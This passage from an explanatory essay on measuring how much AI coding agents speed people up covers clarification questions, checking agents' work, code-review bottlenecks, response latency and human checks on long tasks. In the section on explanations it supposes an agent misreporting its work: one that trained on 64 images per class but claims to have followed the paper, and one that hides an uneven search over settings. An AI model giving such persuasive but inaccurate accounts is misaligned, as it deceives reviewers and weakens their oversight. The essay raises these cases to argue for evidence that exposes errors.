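Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. After training, it asked more relevant questions on new tasks, found more blockers and passed more often. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more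 general than a list of common gaps.

Based on these immediate rewards alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of finding a blocker. In a task with four blockers, finding one adds another 0.25 at the end, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. A threshold this low would suit a person who can answer quickly and would lose a lot from a mistake, but it might produce far too many questions for someone trying to concentrate.

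*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained a model by having a simulated user continue the conversation after each possible reply and basing the reward on how the later turns went. A question can therefore get a higher reward than an immediate answer if it leads to a better result a few turns later. In a study of 201 people that mostly tested help with writing, people spent 10.4% less time with the trained model than with another assistant. This measures people's time directly, which a pass rate doesn't, but it doesn't show how long the writing would have taken without AI.

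### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in ordinary use, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stops itself more often than people interrupt it. The software company Cosmic reports, second-hand, that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. In the public sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected for SWE-chat, interruptions were more common than questions, perhaps because the users and tasks differed.

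Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 stops by Claude Code. In 35% of them, Claude Code offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested approval before acting. Both are checks at a decision point. It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases, to request passwords or other access in 12%, and to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%. Giving up and handing back the whole task isn't among the common reasons listed.

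People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In some of those cases, they were presumably answering a question that Claude Code should have asked.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Experienced users were about twice as likely as new users to let Claude Code act without their approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with about 5%. They seem to let it work and step in when something looks wrong, though they may also be giving it harder tasks. The agent's own decisions about when to stop matter more when fewer of its actions wait for approval.

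Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Its data show that Claude Code asks questions more often as tasks get harder, but not how many of those questions saved the user time.

### Putting a price on questions

A test that rewards an agent only for finding gaps in a request encourages it to ask about everything. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes asking when the request was already complete, but it records only whether the agent asked at any point, so 50 questions count the same as one.

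Trinh and colleagues use a stricter measure called Ask-F1. Precision, P, is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall, R, is the share of blockers that it resolves by asking. The score combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has 80% recall but 8% precision, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

Ask-F1 still doesn't measure the person's time. Suppose a request for a 120-minute task leaves out one detail, and a wrong guess takes 60 minutes to repair. Instructing, waiting and checking take 25 minutes as before, and each question takes the person another 5 minutes.

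| Agent's behaviour | Ask-F1 | Total minutes | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks and guesses right 40% of the time | 0% | 61 | 1.97 |
| Asks only the question it needs to | 100% | 30 | 4.00 |
| Asks ten questions, including the one it needs to | 18% | 75 | 1.60 |

The agent that asks ten questions scores higher on Ask-F1 than the silent agent, but the silent agent is faster. If each question takes five minutes, asking eight or more is worse than never asking. If each question breaks the person's concentration and takes 15 minutes of her time, uplift falls to 0.69 with the agent that asks ten questions but is still 3 with the agent that asks one.

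A test could penalize an agent a set number of minutes for each interruption and add the time needed to repair wrong guesses. UserSWE does something similar by giving less credit for each extra turn. The penalty should be lower for several questions in one message than for the same questions spread over an afternoon. Experimenters could also tell the agent how busy the person is and repeat the task with different penalties. An agent with good judgment would ask fewer questions as the penalty rose, and would drop the least important ones first.

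## Explaining the work and making it easy to check

When an agent hands over work, the person has to decide whether to accept it. The time this takes is the checking term in the assisted-time equation. It depends on her skill, but also on how much there is to read and what evidence the agent provides.

Wang and colleagues define verifiability as the expected agreement between a person's verdict on an output and the true one:

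V(H, C) = E[A(s, y*)]

Here H is the person, C is the agent, s is the person's verdict, and y* is the correct verdict given what she wanted. A is the agreement score, for example 1 if the verdicts match and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over outputs and requests.

With this simple choice of A, someone can score well without checking anything. Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 outputs are right. A person who approves everything agrees with the true verdict 90% of the time but catches none of the ten wrong outputs. A careful reviewer who catches eight of them but mistakenly rejects nine right outputs agrees only 89% of the time. The problem gets worse as agents improve, because approving everything scores even higher. It helps to report separately how many wrong outputs a reviewer rejects and how many right ones she accepts.

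The formula also leaves out time. In the earlier 120-minute example, instructions and waiting take 10 minutes. If the agent's output is right and she needs 15 minutes to confirm that, uplift is 4.8. If she needs 45 minutes, uplift falls to 2.2, even though her verdict and the agent's pass rate are the same.

### Two patches that pass the same tests

Wang and colleagues found that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the reference patches, even when the agents' success rates are high. A reviewer has to read the extra lines, work out why they are there and consider what else they might affect. But a long patch that passes the tests gets the same score as a short one. Maintainers who reject passing patches sometimes object to this verbosity.

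He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that, at one software company, the median pull request the company labelled as AI-authored changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. Part of that gap may come from giving the AI larger jobs. Length is also only a rough guide to checking time, since ten extra lines of clear documentation could save a reviewer several minutes.

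Tests that the agent writes along with its code are less helpful than they seem, because if the agent misunderstood the request, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding. The person therefore has to check whether the tests capture what she wanted. Wang and colleagues say this shifts her mental effort rather than reducing it. They suggest fitting the evidence to the task, such as a visual preview of a web page or a short summary of how a data pipeline handled missing values.

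They also cite a 2026 survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing agents' output. These developers may be reporting some of those gains only because they haven't yet found the faults in that output.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that expose errors

An explanation can make a person more confident without making her more accurate. Suppose the agent reproducing SharpZO trained on 64 images per class instead of the paper's 16. It could write that it followed the paper's procedure and that its 79.3% is within normal variation of the published 79.42%. The researcher would probably accept this. If the agent also listed the number of images it loaded per class beside the paper's number, she would see the mistake in seconds.

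To tell whether an explanation exposes errors or only persuades, an experimenter needs to include wrong outputs and measure how often people accept them. People accept fewer wrong outputs when the explanation exposes errors, while an explanation that only persuades makes them accept more outputs, both right and wrong.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether an AI's explanations help people make more accurate decisions. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice could make people more accurate than either they or the AI were alone, but adding explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was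 correct.

Earlier studies reported that explanations improved decisions, but in those studies the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. The AI's greater accuracy could explain the improvement. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If they are equally accurate, each is right in half of the disagreements, so accepting the AI's answer more often makes no difference on average. If the AI is more accurate, it is right in most disagreements, so an explanation that merely persuades people to accept its answer more often will raise their accuracy.

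These were short questions, and the AI was not a coding agent. Good explanations may be easier to write for agents' work, because a patch or an experiment contains more useful details to point to, such as a particular log entry. But an agent that hasn't noticed its own mistake is unlikely to point to the evidence of it.

### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best teammate

Another 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argues that training an AI for accuracy alone can produce a worse assistant. It considers a person who sees the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or does the task herself. A right decision is worth 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and doing the task herself takes effort worth λ points. If she is right with probability a, she should accept the AI's answer when its confidence is at least

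a − λ/(1 + β)

For example, with a = 0.9, β = 1 and λ = 0.2, she should accept any answer in which the AI has at least 80% confidence. Suppose 70% of cases meet this threshold. A developer then retrains the AI to be two percentage points more accurate on those cases and ten points less accurate on the rest. Its autonomous accuracy falls by 1.6 points, but the accuracy of the person and AI together rises by 1.4 points, because she was already doing the other cases herself.

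This resembles the earlier result about deferral, except that the person now decides which cases to take over. She can do that only if she can predict when the AI will be right, so Bansal and colleagues argue that predictability may be worth a small loss of accuracy. They trained models on data from high-stakes decisions and found that optimizing for the team's expected score could beat optimizing for accuracy. The experiments used the formula instead of real people, and the formula assumes that the AI's confidence is reliable. Coding agents seldom attach a reliable probability to a patch, so a reviewer usually has to read the patch to decide whether to trust it.

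### Code review at 700 companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard University conducted the largest study of how review changes when companies adopt agents. Their records came from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics on engineering teams, and covered more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains that they worked out when each company began using agents, then compared the changes before and after that date across companies that adopted them at different times.

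| Measure | Change after companies introduced agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Time from pull request to merge | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Completed work items | no significant change |

These figures are from UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, which also reports that the share of pull requests where reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled. The work items are entries in project-tracking software such as Jira, and their size and complexity did not change either. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days.

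The companies produced more code but didn't complete significantly more items, which suggests that a measure of coding speed would overstate how much AI helps a company as a whole. The lack of a significant change doesn't prove there was no gain, though, and many companies were still learning to use the tools. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), Chen and Stratton think much of the delay could disappear if AI-written code improves enough to need less review, but their data don't yet show this.

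Jellyfish wrote that code quality did not seem to be suffering in an earlier, smaller version of the study. This could be consistent with the later results, since reviewers who send back twice as many requests may be keeping faults out of the code.

### A company that reviewed less

He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a single company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so He and colleagues treat its results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

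Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at the level of use in April 2026. The initial jump was only about 12%, and the rest came as developers gained experience with the tools. However, developers who were getting more done for other reasons may also have used AI more. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

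Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company kept up partly by expanding automated review from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. The published percentages imply roughly the following for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
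| Received no human review | 11 | 99 |

People did more substantive reviews than before, but the number of changes that no colleague had looked at grew about ninefold. Most of the typical reviewer's additional work was approving changes without comment.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. If lighter review had let in many serious faults, we would expect some sign of it in these figures.

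They are weak reassurance, though, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were reading the code. Bug-fix pull requests per developer also grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. They found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

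### From lines of code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied the same problem among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own.

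| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

At face value, the figures mean that each commit contains about six times as many lines as before, so someone has much more to read. Infobae describes what may be a later edition of this study, with more than 500,000 developers and the same widening gap between code written and software released.

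Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and the effort stays fixed, the current stage's output grows by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when the previous stage supplies 1% more, and σ measures how easily extra material from that stage can make up for a shortage of effort at this one. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code arriving at a stage raises that stage's output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

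The model represents verifiability with a parameter φ, the maximum number of units of AI output a person can approve for each unit of effort she spends reviewing. Output that is easier to check has a higher φ, and if φ were infinite, nobody would need to review it. But effort in the model also includes coordination and design decisions, so we can't tell from the estimate of σ how much of the shortfall comes from checking.

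### What is holding up the extra code

A shortage of reviewers could explain most of the increase in review times even if AI-written code were no harder to check. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to approval is s/(1 − u), where s is the time a review takes and u is the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews already fill. In Chen and Stratton's data, pull requests rose by 23% and the share of employees reviewing them by 14%, so each reviewer had about 8% more requests. If reviewers were already busy 80% of the time, those extra requests would lengthen the total time by 46%, close to the reported 49%. Real review teams don't follow this model exactly, but it shows that reviewers may spend very little extra time reading a pull request that spends ten days in the queue.

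The evidence that AI-written code takes longer to check comes mainly from He and colleagues, who compared pull requests by the same author in the same month. AI-authored requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge and received 9% more human comments. A general shortage of reviewers should delay both kinds of request, so it can't easily explain this difference. The comparison also controls for the size of the change, so it leaves out any delay caused by AI-written changes being longer. But the AI may have received more complex work, or reviewers may have left its requests until last. None of these studies measured how long reviewers spent reading the code.

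Whether work is hard to check is also a separate question from whether it is good. When a reviewer finds a fault and asks for a correction, the check has worked. The near doubling of such requests in Chen and Stratton's data could mean that agents make more mistakes, that their mistakes are easy to see, or that reviewers look at AI-written code more critically.

The additional work may also be worth less. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in most of the four online marketplaces they examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A growing share of new applications failed to attract even a modest audience. The data can't show whether the new applications are poor or people need more time to discover them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the added pull requests were larger on average and included proportionally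 more new features. This is evidence that developers weren't simply splitting up their work to meet the target, but not that anybody needed the features.

Some practitioners think writing code was never the main constraint. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release procedures among the things that delayed software before agents. In a GitLab survey reported by IT Brew, 85% of 1,528 software professionals said AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, but GitLab sells tools for review and validation.

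Of these explanations, the shortage of reviewers has the most direct support, because the load per reviewer doubled at the company where He and colleagues measured it. Work that is hard to check probably adds to the delay too, but nobody has measured well by how much.

### What a benchmark could detect

A benchmark could measure verifiability by giving reviewers work from several models on the same tasks, with equal numbers of correct and faulty outputs from each. Reviewers would not be told which outputs were faulty, and the experimenters would record each verdict and how many minutes it took. Because the share of faulty outputs is fixed, a model that is usually right could not score well merely because reviewers approve everything. METR's maintainers recorded how long their reviews took, so collecting these times is practical, though expert reviewers are expensive.

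Patch length is much easier to record, and any benchmark with a reference solution could already report it. Training on it would be risky, because a model could learn to write short patches that nobody can follow. Experimenters could test for persuasion by showing the agent's explanation to half of the reviewers and checking whether that half accepts more of the faulty patches.

Testing a model cannot show that a company has too few reviewers. Benchmarks are also poorly suited to finding low-value work, because their designers choose tasks they consider worth doing. A benchmark might detect an agent adding unrequested features, but it would not detect a team using a capable agent to build a product nobody wants.

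### Checking a research claim

Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not extend beyond software, and the estimates could be very different for machine learning research. A reviewer can often run a program on an example and see within seconds whether it works. A claim that a new training method improves accuracy by half a percentage point is much harder to check, because training results vary with the random starting values.

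Suppose that repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of half a point. A researcher who runs each method once then learns almost nothing about a half-point difference between them. With n runs of each, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/n), so she needs eight runs of each, or 16 in total, for half a point to be twice the standard error. If a run takes two hours on one graphics processor, checking that one number takes 32 hours of computing. She can't safely build on the claim until the runs finish.

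An agent can launch all 16 runs by itself, but the researcher still has to judge whether the comparison was fair. If the agent tried 40 settings for the new method and only two for the old one, more runs with the chosen settings would confirm the improvement without revealing the uneven search. She could discover it by reconstructing the search from the agent's logs, which might take an afternoon. If the agent printed the number of settings it had tried beside each result, she could reject the comparison in a minute, before using any of the 32 hours.

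## Response time and the pace of work

A researcher who needs 16 training runs before she can believe a half-point improvement can go home while they finish. If she asks the agent about the first log and the reply takes eight minutes, she may well sit and wait for it, and so lose more of her own time to the question than to the much longer training runs.

Time to first output is the time between sending a message and the first word or action of the reply. Time to a finished turn is the time between sending the message and the agent stopping, when the person can respond to what it did. The number of turns is how many of these exchanges the task needs. Multiplying the average time to a finished turn by the number of turns gives the computer's time on the task.

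If she does something else during a long turn, she often spends much less time than that waiting idly. But when she comes back, she needs a few minutes to remember where she was, and those minutes count as waiting too, since an immediate reply would have saved them.

### Twelve short turns or four long ones

Suppose a person spends one minute per turn reading the reply and writing the next message. A fast model takes 20 seconds to reply and needs 12 turns to finish a task. A stronger, slower model needs only four turns but takes eight minutes to reply each time.

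| Model | What she does during a turn | Her time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Waits | 12 × (1 min + 20 s) = 16 min |
| Slow | Waits | 4 × (1 + 8) = 36 min |
| Slow | Other work, losing 3 minutes at each return | 4 × (1 + 3) = 16 min |

A task takes n turns, and in each turn the model works for d minutes and the user gives it a minutes of attention. If she waits while the model works, the task takes n × (a + d) minutes of her time. If she does something else and loses k minutes each time she returns, it takes n × (a + k). When k is 3, the slow model and the fast one take the same amount of her time. If she can get back into the task in one minute, the slow model takes eight minutes of her time, half as much as the fast one. If she needs six minutes, it takes 28.

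The calculation assumes that she has other work she can usefully do in eight-minute pieces. She also gets her result later, after 48 minutes instead of 16, because the slow model's turns add 32 minutes to her own 16.

### What a generous time limit leaves out

Models that reason at length before acting often score higher. Autonomous evaluations rarely penalize an agent for using all the time allowed, so a developer who cares only about the score has little reason to choose a faster setting.

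Suppose longer reasoning raises the pass rate from 50% to 60% on tasks that take an hour by hand, and the person redoes every failure. She now redoes one fewer task in ten, which saves her an average of six minutes per task. If the reasoning also adds 15 minutes of waiting per task, she loses nine minutes overall, even though the naive prediction rises from 2 to 2.5. On eight-hour tasks, the same ten points would save her 48 minutes, far more than the 15 she spends waiting. A score that ignores time is therefore most misleading for short tasks when someone is waiting at the screen.

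SWE-Together, the benchmark built from real coding sessions, does record time, with a table giving minutes and tokens (the word fragments a model writes) per task.

| Model | Pass rate | Minutes | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 23.3 | 74,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 10.7 | 29,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 23.2 | 42,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 24.5 | 41,700 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 38.8 | 41,600 |
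| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 21.0 | 49,800 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 36.2 | 43,400 |

Wu and colleagues at Meta describe time and capability as only weakly linked. In these figures, the correlation between pass rate and minutes is −0.55, so models with higher pass rates were if anything quicker, but it weakens to −0.30 without MiniMax-2.7. Seven models are too few to establish either correlation.

Wu and colleagues warn that server location and infrastructure may have affected the times. The token counts support this. GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.6 wrote almost the same amount, yet GLM-5.1 took 15 minutes longer, so the servers could account for much of the difference. GPT-5.5 was quick mainly because it wrote little. Opus 4.8 produced slightly more tokens per second than GPT-5.5, averaged over the whole task, but wrote two and a half times as many.

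Suppose a person waits through every turn and redoes every failed task by hand. Opus 4.8's pass rate is five points higher than GPT-5.5's, but she waits 12.6 minutes longer for it per task. Ignoring the small difference in how many corrections the two models needed, Opus 4.8 saves her time only on tasks that would take her more than 252 minutes (12.6/0.05), or just over four hours, by hand. For shorter tasks she should prefer GPT-5.5, despite its lower pass rate.

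### Delays of seconds

Concern about waiting for computers long predates language models. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, trace it to an analysis by Miller, who suggested that a pause of about four seconds can break a person's train of thought. Later design guidelines held that a response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within a second preserves the flow of thought, and attention drifts after about ten seconds. These rules came from systems that did something predictable, such as opening a file.

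Tan and colleagues tested whether they hold for a chat assistant. They gave 240 people short writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o and delayed the first word of every reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People sent about the same number of prompts at each delay. They rated the two-second replies as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than the nine-second (6.09) and twenty-second (6.11) replies. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

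This is only weak evidence that speed doesn't matter. People sent between five and six prompts on average, so the longest delay added less than two minutes to a session of about 25 minutes. But the ratings suggest that users may judge answers to be better when a model is slower, which would bias comparisons based on user ratings of answer quality.

Programmers using early autocomplete also lost little time to waiting. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers complete a short task with GitHub Copilot and then label a recording of their session. Waiting for suggestions took 4.2% of the time, or about half a minute of an average 12-minute session. Thinking about suggestions and verifying them took 22.4%, more than any other activity.

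An autocomplete tool can therefore waste more of a programmer's time by showing a poor suggestion than by showing a good one late. If a suggestion takes 3 seconds to read and saves 12 seconds when she accepts it, the tool should show it only if she is more than 25% likely to accept it.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its autocomplete model on users' live reactions to teach it when not to make a suggestion. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company's own account, Jain reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer useless ones to read.

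But accepting a suggestion doesn't necessarily save time. Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion and put off checking it. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

### Delays of minutes

Agents take longer to reply than autocomplete, but in early 2025 waiting still took up little of developers' working time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's randomized trial, in which developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. On the 44 issues where AI was allowed and the recordings were usable, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and about 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output.

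Instant replies would thus have saved them about 4% of their time, too little to explain why AI slowed them down in that trial. Waiting may have taken up somewhat more time than this, since developers were also idle for a higher share of the time when they could use AI, and one admitted that he "spends time on Twitter" while the AI works. Another, though, said he never waited more than about 20 seconds.

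The figure is probably out of date for people who use agents heavily. Becker and colleagues note that models generated no more than a few thousand tokens in normal use of Cursor at the time, whereas the models in SWE-Together generated 30,000 to 74,000 per task. They expect a trade-off between speed and reliability, with the best balance depending on the field and on how people use the AI.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared Copilot, an assistant that needs constant attention, with OpenHands, an agent that can work unattended. Twenty students who used Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent spent 40 minutes with each. They solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands.

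| Average for correct solutions | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| User's time, excluding the agent's running time | 25.1 min | 12.5 min |
| Total time | 25.1 min | 27.9 min |

Whether the agent was faster depends on what people did during the 15.4 minutes it was running. Someone who used all of that time productively would finish with half the effort, while someone who just watched would take about 11% longer than with Copilot. To break even, a user had to do 2.8 minutes of useful work while the agent ran, which doesn't seem hard. But each participant had only one task to work on, and some complained of "just kind of sitting there".

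These averages also cover different tasks, because they exclude failed attempts. Nobody solved the data analysis problems with Copilot, so those problems count only towards the agent's average. This could make the agent look slower than it would on identical tasks.

### Paying for a faster reply

In February 2026 Anthropic began selling faster output from the same model. Its *Fast mode* documentation describes a setting that produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. According to *快速模式*, a Chinese version of the documentation, the setting speeds up output but does not shorten the wait before it starts.

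Willison (2026) reported that fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 launched at $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal $25. A later Anthropic price list gives $80 for Claude Fable 5.2 in fast mode.

In the earlier example, fast mode could cut each of the slow model's turns from eight minutes to 3.2. A person who waits for the model would then finish in 16.8 minutes instead of 36, nearly as quickly as with the fast model. But if half of each eight-minute turn is spent running tests, which fast mode doesn't speed up, she would still need 26.4 minutes.

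Fast mode's price can be reasonable for someone who would otherwise sit idle. In SWE-Together, Opus 4.6 wrote 42,000 tokens per task, which would cost $6.30 at fast mode's launch price instead of $1.05. The total would be higher, because agents also read a great deal and input costs more in fast mode too. Fast mode could save at most 14 of the 23 minutes per task, which would be worth $35 at the $150 an hour that METR paid its developers.

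Anthropic recommends Claude's Fast Mode for live debugging and rapid iteration, and the standard speed for longer autonomous runs, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports. Both settings use the same model, so they should score about the same on an autonomous evaluation with a generous time limit. A person working interactively might get noticeably more uplift from the faster, more expensive setting.

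### Running several agents at once

Delay matters less, but still matters, when a person can run a dozen agents in parallel and turn to whichever has finished. In the earlier example of the slow model, each turn takes four minutes of her time, one of attention and three lost in returning to the work, and then keeps the agent busy for eight. Three agents are therefore enough to fill her time, and a fourth would have to wait for her. If each agent took four minutes per turn instead of eight, two agents would be enough, and she would get just as much done.

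But she would still spend 16 minutes on each task, so with three slow agents she finishes 3.75 tasks an hour, the same as with one fast model and no switching. To do better, she needs agents that finish in fewer turns or are easier to come back to. Working alone matters a great deal here, because an agent that needs one turn instead of four takes only four minutes of her time.

Those figures leave out the time she spends separately checking the finished work, which running agents in parallel doesn't shorten. If checking takes 15 minutes per task, each task takes 31 minutes of her time with the agent that needs four turns and 19 with the agent that needs one. Cutting the turns by three quarters therefore raises her output by a factor of only 1.6. If she hands the checks to colleagues, the work may just wait for them instead, as it did at companies where pull requests grew faster than the number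 of reviewers.

The loss at each return is the least certain number in this calculation, and it may well grow with the number of agents. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used logs from programmers' code editors and found that the number of times AI users switched back to the editor window rose over time by 6.4 a month, while the number for non-users fell by 7.6 a month. About as many people reported that AI had increased their switching as reported a decrease. The logs record switches but not how long programmers took to recover from each one, and programmers who chose to use AI may have differed from non-users in other ways.

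In a survey reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 51% of technical staff who used agents said that agents had lowered their mental load, and 31% said agents had raised it. The students in Chen and colleagues' experiment also found the agent less demanding than Copilot. But the students ran one agent at a time, and the survey figures don't separate people with one agent from people with ten. A researcher watching ten training runs could easily miss that one of them can't finish in time.

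In machine learning research, experiments often take much longer than the model's replies. If each experiment runs for two hours, cutting the model's reply from eight minutes to 20 seconds shortens the cycle from 128 minutes to just over 120, or by 6%. Parallel agents can help when the experiments are independent. With 16 graphics processors, 16 repeated runs would take two hours instead of 32. Parallel agents help much less when each experiment depends on the previous result, and many researchers can't afford enough processors to run everything at once.

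The longest delay in such a project may be the wait for the researcher. If a run ends at seven in the evening and the agent needs her to choose between two follow-up experiments, the processors sit idle until she reads the message at nine the next morning. A model that replied instantly would not shorten this 14-hour delay, but the agent could have avoided it by asking her before she left which experiment to run after each likely result.

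## Whether people make up for the AI's weak long-run judgment

A researcher who chooses the agent's next experiment is supplying judgment that the agent may lack. If a little of this judgment keeps the agent on course through a long project, the agent's autonomous score will understate how much faster she works. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Agents fail at long tasks mainly through errors of direction, such as choosing a poor approach or sticking with one that has failed, and not because they can't carry out the steps.
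2. People notice these errors.
3. Correcting the errors takes less time than the agent saves.
4. People step in when they should and otherwise leave the agent alone.

If all four are true, many runs that an autonomous evaluation counts as failures would have succeeded with a few words from a person. Complementarity means a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Uplift only requires them to do better than the person does alone.

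### A check every five steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. An agent working alone succeeds in 36% of its runs (0.95^20).

Now suppose a person checks the work after every five steps and sends back any segment that contains an error. The agent gets a segment right with probability g = 0.95^5, or about 77%. If she catches every error, every run eventually succeeds, and the agent does an average of 4/0.774, or 5.2, segments of work instead of 4. If she checked only at the end and made the agent start again after each failure, it would do an average of 11.2 segments.

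If she misses a share m of the bad segments, the share of accepted segments that are right is g/(g + m(1 − g)). The task succeeds only if all four accepted segments are right, so its success rate is that share to the fourth power.

| Bad segments she misses | Tasks that succeed | Segments of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.2 |
| 30% | 71% | 4.8 |
| 60% | 52% | 4.4 |
| All | 36% | 4.0 |

Suppose the task takes eight hours by hand, each check takes 15 minutes, and instructions and waiting take no time. If she catches every bad segment, she spends 78 minutes per task, an uplift of 6.2. If she misses 30% of the bad segments and later has to redo the ruined tasks by hand, she averages 208 minutes, an uplift of 2.3. The naive prediction from a 36% pass rate is an uplift of 1.56, so the autonomous score understates her uplift in both cases.

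Longer checks remove this advantage. If each check takes an hour, which is half the time she would need to do the segment by hand, uplift is 1.55 when she catches everything and 1.14 when she misses 30%.

The example assumes that steps fail independently, that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, that she never rejects good work, and that the agent can undo a bad segment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides data from 2,518 recorded agent runs that can be used to check the first assumption. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. At those rates, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run, close to the 5% in the example. But because the errors cluster in fewer runs, 54% of 20-step runs would contain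 no error. A person who misses 30% of bad segments would raise this to 82%, a gain of 28 points instead of the 36 in the example.

A wrong step doesn't always ruin the task. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents still solved 72% of tasks after making a mistake, often because a failing test exposed it. Agents operating a computer through a terminal solved only 19% of tasks after a mistake, although they usually noticed it. Human checks should therefore help most where the environment gives the agent little useful feedback.

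A second attempt may also repeat the first mistake. If the agent misread the request, it will probably misread it again if she sends the segment back without an explanation, so she has to find the cause as well as the error.

### Why long tasks fail

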